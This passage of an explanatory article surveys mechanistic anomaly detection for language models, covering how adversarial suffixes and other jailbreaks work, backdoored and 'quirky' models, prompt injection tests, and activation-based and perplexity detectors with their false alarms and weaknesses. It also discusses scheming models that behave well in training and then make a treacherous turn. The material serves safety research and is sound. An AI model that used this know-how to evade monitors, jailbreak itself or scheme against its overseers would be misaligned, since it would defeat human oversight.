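The first row shows two identical outputs that seem to have different causes, as in the vault. The other rows show that the answer depends on the numbers only when the string is absent. Another commenter agreed that this is intuitively a different reason for the output.

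Such strings could realistically exist. At Google DeepMind, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) inserted text into single-digit additions and made every model they tested, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2, give wrong answers. They could also steer models to a particular wrong answer. Forcing the same answer to every sum is harder, since the string has to work on sums that weren't part of the search. But Geiping and colleagues found similarly general 16-token strings, which made Llama 2 end a conversation immediately whatever came before.

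### When the forced answer is right

The commenter who agreed that the reason is different also saw a problem with the 78 + 92 example, where the forced answer is correct. Nobody fully understands how these strings work, so it is hard to tell to what extent the unusual mechanism is present in that case.

Suppose the model gives 170 a probability of 98% without the string and 99.9% with it. The string may have stopped the model from adding the numbers and produced the answer by itself. Or the model may have added the numbers as usual, while the string made an already likely answer more likely. If each cause was sufficient alone, removing either one would leave the answer at 170, so "the reason" for the answer is ambiguous even to someone who can see everything inside the model.

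Researchers could narrow this down by running the prompt with the string but replacing the activations for the two numbers with those from 78 + 93. If the model still answered 170, the string would be enough by itself to produce that answer. To test whether the addition was also enough, they would have to block the string's influence and leave the activations for the numbers unchanged. Two positive results would confirm that the answer had two sufficient causes, but they wouldn't settle whether a detector should flag it.

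Jenner has discussed a similar case involving backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that a trigger in the input sets off. A benchmark could include only inputs on which the backdoor's answer is correct, so that the output would not reveal the backdoor. Jenner thinks this would be an unfair test of a detector, because the normal explanation still accounts for those outputs fairly well. By the same argument, a detector that did not flag 78 + 92 would not clearly be wrong.

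Training can make the two causes easier to separate. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes "quirky" models, which the group trained to answer accurately when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob:". The rule sometimes gives the right answer, but the name still indicates which method the model learned to use.

Wrong answers are clearer examples of an unusual cause. They may also be much easier to detect, since anyone can check the sum.

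### Which jailbreaks fit the description?

In the last comment of the exchange, the writer accepted these difficulties but still felt that suffixes from greedy search, and other jailbreaks such as those from h4rm3l, were good examples of a model that "does thing for anomalous reasons". This was an intuition, and the writer gave no separate argument for h4rm3l, whose attacks are short programs that combine encodings, stories and other changes to the text.

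The arithmetic example supports the intuition for suffixes that work on many requests. Such a suffix makes the model open with an agreeable phrase whatever the user asks for, much as the string makes it answer 170 whatever the sum. Experiments that traced the effect of suffixes to their unusually large share of the model's attention also fit this account.

However, Geiping and colleagues found recognisable tricks in many strings that look like gibberish. Some strings contain fragments of programming commands, and the model seems to respond as though it were running code, where the rules for conversation don't apply. Others switch between languages. Some leave a bracket open, which the model closes in its reply, as if it were finishing the user's text instead of answering it. The model often behaves normally again after closing the bracket. Reading code, switching languages and closing brackets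 are ordinary skills. The researchers also found longer strings harder to interpret, so the case for an anomalous reason may be stronger for some suffixes than for others.

The commenters didn't discuss persuasion or fiction, and their reasoning is less convincing for jailbreaks that use them. If a user asks the toy model for a story in which a tour guide names the capital of France, the model may write it the way it writes any other story. Many-shot jailbreaks rely on in-context learning, which the model uses all the time. A user who keeps repeating the plain question may also eventually get a prohibited answer by chance. The same computation that usually leads to a refusal would have produced that answer, so even a perfect detector of anomalous mechanisms would miss it.

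One way to make the comparison more precise is to find a pattern that holds on trusted inputs and check whether it still holds under the jailbreak. On trusted inputs, for example, a model might refuse whenever it represents a request as harmful. A jailbreak breaks this pattern if the model still represents the request as harmful but no longer refuses. If the jailbreak instead makes the request look harmless to the model, the pattern still holds, and the model answers as it would any harmless request.

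Readability may be a poor guide to which jailbreaks are anomalous. DeepInception and PAIR both produce readable text, but in the JailbreakScope experiments, probes at the last layer still classified DeepInception's nested stories as harmless, while they classified PAIR's prompts as harmful. This evidence is only suggestive, since the model may not rely on what the probes detect.

Whether a jailbreak counts as anomalous also depends on the trusted set. If the set contains no fiction, the model's handling of any story may count as anomalous. If it contains thousands of harmless stories, a jailbreak framed as fiction may look normal.

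### Strange text and strange mechanisms

Jailbreaks from gradient search also have a practical drawback as test cases because their text looks strange. A perplexity filter can reject many of them without examining the target model's activations. If a benchmark contained only suffixes and ordinary questions, a detector could score well by recognising odd text, which would not help it detect a treacherous turn that began with an ordinary request.

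A better benchmark would include equally strange text that doesn't change the model's behaviour, such as random suffixes and failed jailbreaks, and would count an alarm on any of it as a mistake. It could also include jailbreaks in fluent prose, although these may not involve an anomalous mechanism.

Jenner notes that flagging everything unfamiliar is sometimes acceptable. If the trusted inputs cover nearly every situation a system will encounter, false alarms will be rare enough for people to investigate each one. That might suit a system with a narrow job, but users of a public chatbot send such varied messages that its developers would probably struggle to collect trusted inputs covering nearly all of them.

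### Attackers and models with aims of their own

A jailbroken model behaves badly because an attacker has added something to its input, and a detector may be able to pick up the effects of that addition. A model making a treacherous turn would instead be acting on its own aims, and its input might contain nothing unusual except a sign that the opportunity had arrived.

Jenner raises the related problem that a scheming system might behave well in training and badly afterwards for the same underlying reason, since both serve its goal. A detector that traced the behaviour only as far as the goal would find nothing new. It would also have to detect that the system, for the first time, judged its chances of taking over to be favourable. A detector that works well on suffixes might fail here.

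Backdoors are a more common test than adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. The advantage of a backdoor is that the tester knows two mechanisms exist, because someone trained the second one into the model. But this training also makes backdoors unlike a treacherous turn. Jenner and colleagues point out that a scheming model would show the bad behaviour without ever having practised it, so they suggest that adversarial examples might be a better stand-in for a treacherous turn.

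The choice of test case affects which methods appear to work. Training a model further on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, because the model may forget the trigger. It would make little sense against a scheming model, because the trusted data is what that model was ordinarily trained on. A researcher who tested only on backdoors could recommend a method that can't address the original problem of scheming.

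This argument is strongest for forced outputs such as the random numbers, which nobody trained the model to produce. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because a model may have learned to continue harmful text before its safety training, and a jailbreak could bring back that behaviour instead of creating a new one. If the aim is to imitate a treacherous turn, forced outputs may be the better test, even though they are less harmful.

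### Attempts to define a reason

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism and that the examples depend on intuition. They consider finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC has been trying to build one from heuristic arguments, which estimate how a computation will behave by analysing its structure. These arguments can fall short of proof, and they treat two quantities as independent until someone finds a connection and revises the estimate.

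For example, suppose the diamond in the vault also sits on a pressure plate. Across a large set of cases, the camera shows a diamond half the time and the plate registers its weight half the time. If the two were independent, both would happen in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. If both actually happen in 50% of cases, the diamond's presence can explain the extra 25 percentage points, because it affects both sensors.

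Christiano hoped that connections like this would also reduce false alarms. If a new defence keeps the diamond in place, the sensors still agree because of the diamond, whereas if a thief fakes both readings, they agree for some other reason. A detector that looked for the usual connection could therefore accept the new defence and still flag the theft.

These explanations are meant for algorithms rather than people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical one written in a formal language, which an algorithm would use to predict the network's behaviour. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

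*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, explains that a "mechanistic" estimate never relies on unseen behaviour resembling behaviour already seen. In one example, every number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04, assuming the other numbers are similar. The mechanistic estimate treats each unchecked number as equally likely to score +1 or −1, independently of the rest, so their expected total is zero and the estimate is 40 ÷ 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

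If the independence assumption is wrong, someone would have to find the structure it misses and add it to the estimate. ARC accepts this extra work because sampling could fail badly on a deceptive model, which might behave well on every input its developers checked.

ARC has an estimator of this kind for the average output of simple networks, and it is on average more efficient than sampling when the weights are random. ARC has not developed a theory of anomalous reasons. According to the same ARC researcher, nobody has managed to turn the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold. ARC is concentrating on why models perform well.

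Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and explained the decision in *Returning to ARC*. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for whatever a network does, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%. ARC's plan needs both to be true. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

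## Can a detector catch jailbreaks by their unusual internal computation?

Researchers have no agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism, so most have tested simpler detectors that flag an input if the model's activations on it look unlike its activations on trusted inputs. These detectors have caught many jailbreaks from methods that were not in the data used to fit them. But they often react to unfamiliar text rather than unfamiliar computation, and they raise too many false alarms to be used alone on a busy public service.

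### Measuring the distance from normal

The simplest detector needs a set of trusted inputs and the activations from one layer of the model:

1. The program runs the model on each trusted input and records the layer's activations, usually at the last token of the prompt.
2. It computes their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together.
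3. For a new input with activations x, it computes D = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).
4. It flags the input if D is above a threshold. For a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the tester picks the value of D that 1% of a fresh set of trusted inputs exceed.

D is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from a cloud of other points. Suppose the layer had only two activations, with a mean of (5, 3) on the trusted inputs. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. For a new input whose activations differ from the mean by a and b, the formula becomes

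D = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) ÷ 0.36

An input at (7, 5) has a = 2 and b = 2, so D = 4.4, while an input at (7, 1) has a = 2 and b = −2, so D = 40. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the second breaks the usual pattern. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them have a D above 9.2, so a detector with that threshold would flag (7, 1) and pass (7, 5).

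A real layer may have 4,096 activations, which gives a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer trusted inputs than activations, the matrix has no inverse, so researchers have to simplify it, for example by keeping only the directions in which the trusted inputs vary most. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a version that uses two means, one for safe inputs and one for unsafe ones, and flags inputs far from both.

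### How filters and classifiers differ

Perplexity filters score the text alone. *SALLIE* (2026) describes one that uses GPT-2, a small older language model, to compute the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a prompt.

Averaging scores across tokens can hide a short stretch of strange text. Suppose ordinary tokens score 3 on average and each token of a 20-token suffix scores 10. Adding the suffix raises the average from 3 to 6.5 for a 20-token request, but only to 3.3 for a 400-token request. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports this dilution in conversations where a model lied about a failed function call, because only a few tokens were unusual. Boreiko and colleagues' filter avoids the problem by checking eight tokens at a time.

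A classifier needs examples of what it should catch, and may fail on inputs unlike them. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that detected malicious inputs with more than 98% accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar data. Kirch and colleagues found similarly poor transfer between jailbreak methods.

Text-based classifiers did better in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025). When the study left one type of jailbreak at a time out of the training data, the share of missed jailbreaks rose to 8%. Results were almost perfect on three types of privilege escalation, but the training data still contained the other two whenever one was left out, so the omitted type wasn't entirely new.

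A distance detector doesn't depend on known jailbreaks, but its alarms are harder to interpret. Activations reflect both the text and what the model does with it, so a large D can mean unfamiliar input, unfamiliar computation (a mechanistic anomaly), or both.

### The tuned lens

The last step of a language model turns the final layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The tuned lens adds a small trained translator to each earlier layer, so researchers can see what the model would predict at that point. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the right answer might rise steadily from layer to layer, but an adversarial prompt might make it rise and then collapse.

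Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tested whether such differences reveal prompt injections. They gave Pythia 12B, an open model, nine sets of questions, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log-probability of each answer option at every layer, then fitted standard outlier detectors to the values from normal prompts only.

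They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares the tuned lens, using an outlier detector called local outlier factor, with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance at the model's middle layer.

| Task | Tuned lens | Middle-layer distance |
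|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI, QQP and SST-2 | 1.00 on each | 1.00 on each |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The simpler distance did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks. Both methods tended to do best on tasks where the injection was most effective. The injection cut the model's accuracy from 67.1% to zero on BoolQ, but only from 95.5% to 62.6% on SciQ. Because the model often answered SciQ questions correctly despite the injection, some of the supposedly anomalous cases may have involved little unusual computation.

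*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) repeated the test on newer models. As before, trained lenses reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the five easy tasks, but detection was weak on tasks that require knowledge, such as ARC and SciQ.

These experiments mainly show that a detector can recognise an unusual input. Every injected prompt contained nearly the same extra sentence, and no normal prompt had a harmless addition of similar length, so the detector based on middle-layer distance could have scored perfectly just by picking up that sentence. The tuned-lens results are slightly better evidence of unusual processing, because that detector used only the answer probabilities, which contain much less information about the wording.

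### Models that answer in two ways

EleutherAI's "quirky" models answer accurately for "Alice" and follow an unreliable rule for "Bob". They are a better test of whether a detector responds to unusual computation, because the questions look alike. A simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on the original version, but it could have succeeded by detecting the name. EleutherAI therefore made a harder version with several names of each kind. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four Alice-like names. They then had to distinguish hard questions with twelve new Alice-like names from those with twelve new Bob-like names.

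The group also tried attribution patching, which estimates how the model's answer would change if part of its computation changed. For example, it can estimate the effect of replacing one attention head's output with that head's average output. These estimates should give more information about how the model reaches its answer than the activations alone.

Detectors based on attribution didn't consistently outperform those based on activations. On models built from Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.853 for the best attribution-based detector. Combining activations and attributions gave at most 0.854. Attribution did better on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. An activation-based detector reached 0.936 when it could also use the whole unlabelled test set, but that would be too late to stop the first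 jailbreak.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared these detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The next table gives the AUROC for four tasks, averaged across detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
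| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked well across all models and tasks. The best detector that used only trusted data averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Some of Llama's low scores are unsurprising, because on those tasks it hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. But it had learned to do so on the city population and sentiment tasks, so the detectors missed a real difference there.

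EleutherAI found that detection depended strongly on how far apart the average activations were for Alice-like and Bob-like names. These averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. A model can evidently switch to another rule without moving its activations very far, which is a serious problem for any detector that measures distance. The group gave the work lower priority after these results.

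More encouragingly, the Mahalanobis detector didn't rely on wrong answers on Mistral. Its AUROC was 0.828 when Bob's rule gave the same answer as Alice's and 0.790 when the answers differed. But the test can't show whether the detector picked up the rule the model used or only the model's internal record of which kind of name it had read.

### Comparing computations through the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a newer method that looks for shared mechanisms without measuring distances between activations. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, it measures how much probability the model still gives to its original answers, both on trusted inputs and on the new one. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, these probabilities should rise and fall together.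 A new input is suspicious if its probability changes independently of those for all the trusted inputs.

They tested this on a model with a backdoor. The model replied normally unless a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer, which made it produce a fixed hostile phrase. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982, while the Mahalanobis distance had 0.554, barely better than guessing. A software engineer's biography isn't unusual text, so the method was probably not just detecting unusual inputs. But the hostile phrase was unlike any trusted reply, and that alone could have revealed the backdoor.

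The quirky addition model avoids this problem because it replies "True" or "False" in both modes. Keenan and colleagues separated Alice from Bob perfectly on this model. This is the best evidence so far that a detector can respond to a mechanism, although they used the easier version with only two names and gave the detector all the test inputs at once. They haven't tested the method on jailbreaks of language models. Their closest test was on adversarial images, where the method's AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 depending on the attack.

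The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on a 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter one, while methods based on activations took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model.

### Jailbreak methods absent during fitting

Feng and colleagues tested jailbreaks directly. They trained their own safeguard classifiers, which they call guard models, on data that contained no jailbreaks, then added a perplexity score, a Mahalanobis distance or both. The table shows how many of 583 jailbreak conversations each combination caught when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The last column gives false alarms on safe conversations translated into Swahili, which the training data didn't include.

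| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms on Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| With both | 70.0% | 97.8% |

The additions caught many jailbreaks that the guard model missed, but the distance also flagged almost everything in Swahili, so it was detecting unfamiliar inputs. It couldn't have detected an unusual mechanism in the target model, because Feng and colleagues measured the activations of the guard model as it read the finished conversation.

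False alarms of this kind may be easy to fix one at a time. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's data, its false-alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average detection did not drop. A developer would still have to find each group of users whom the detector wrongly flags. The distance also did little to catch less conspicuous failures. It caught 1.8% of conversations in which a model wrote insecure code, while the guard model alone caught none.

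Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, track a prompt's activations through every layer of the target model. Their detector compares each new prompt with 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by how close they are to the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. A harmless prompt usually stays near other harmless prompts throughout. A jailbreak tends to look harmful in some layers and harmless in later ones, and the detector flags that irregular path.

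Across ten jailbreak methods and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the detector's average AUROC was 0.940. Against GCG, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged 2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. Another detector, which uses a separate language model to assess each prompt, caught 99% of the jailbreaks but flagged 55% of these harmless prompts.

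The 2% is partly due to the choice of reference prompts, which included 200 similar harmless prompts from the same benchmark. Some of the harmful reference prompts also came from the collection of requests that the researchers turned into jailbreaks, which may have made those jailbreaks easier to recognise.

The change from harmful to harmless between layers fits the idea of an unusual mechanism, because a plain harmful request doesn't normally produce it. But a prompt that disguises a harmful request is also an unusual input. Zhang and colleagues could have distinguished an unusual mechanism from an unusual input by checking whether the detector flags failed jailbreaks less often than successful ones.

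*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported even higher scores on models that accept images. At each layer, a simple classifier uses the model's activations to estimate how harmful the input is. A second network learns the usual pattern of these estimates for safe inputs and flags inputs that depart from it. On five attacks that neither part was trained on, the AUROC was at least 0.9997 for all three models tested. HiddenDetect, an earlier detector based on activations, ranged from 0.34 to almost 1.00 on the same attacks.

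This detector also flags plain harmful requests, which the model would refuse anyway. It therefore shows that traces of the harmful content remain detectable when a jailbreak disguises the request. This is useful for a safeguard, but it isn't evidence of an unusual mechanism.

All these results come from attacks that weren't aimed at the detector, and attackers who optimise against activation-based detectors can weaken them.

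### When jailbreaks are rare

Most of these tests use large numbers of anomalous inputs, often as many as normal ones. On a public service nearly every request is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 95% of jailbreaks with 1% false alarms. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are jailbreaks, and the detector flags 95 of them.
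- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. With the 5% false-alarm rate in the test by Zhang and colleagues, 0.19% would be correct. Half the alarms would be correct if the detector flagged only about one in 10,500 harmless requests. None of the experiments above measured false alarms at a rate that low.

Instead of blocking the user, an alarm could trigger a second check that uses more compute, as in Anthropic's deployed classifiers. If the second detector also caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged 1% of harmless requests, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 jailbreaks and 100 harmless requests would remain, so 47% of the final alarms would be correct. Keenan and colleagues suggest using their method for this second check. It takes 12 seconds per request, so checking 10,094 alarms would take about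 34 hours on one data-centre GPU, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all million requests.

How much combining detectors helps depends on how independent their errors are, and two detectors based on activations may make many of the same errors. Johnston and colleagues found that such detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, even when they used different formulas. Attribution-based detectors differed more from them, but combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

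A developer could also count alarms per account, but this is less reliable because the same users tend to trigger false alarms repeatedly. If false alarms were independent, a harmless user would have less than a one in 700,000 chance of triggering at least five in 20 requests, while 20 jailbreak attempts would trigger about 19. But the detector that flagged 98.4% of Swahili conversations would flag an ordinary Swahili speaker about as often as an attacker.
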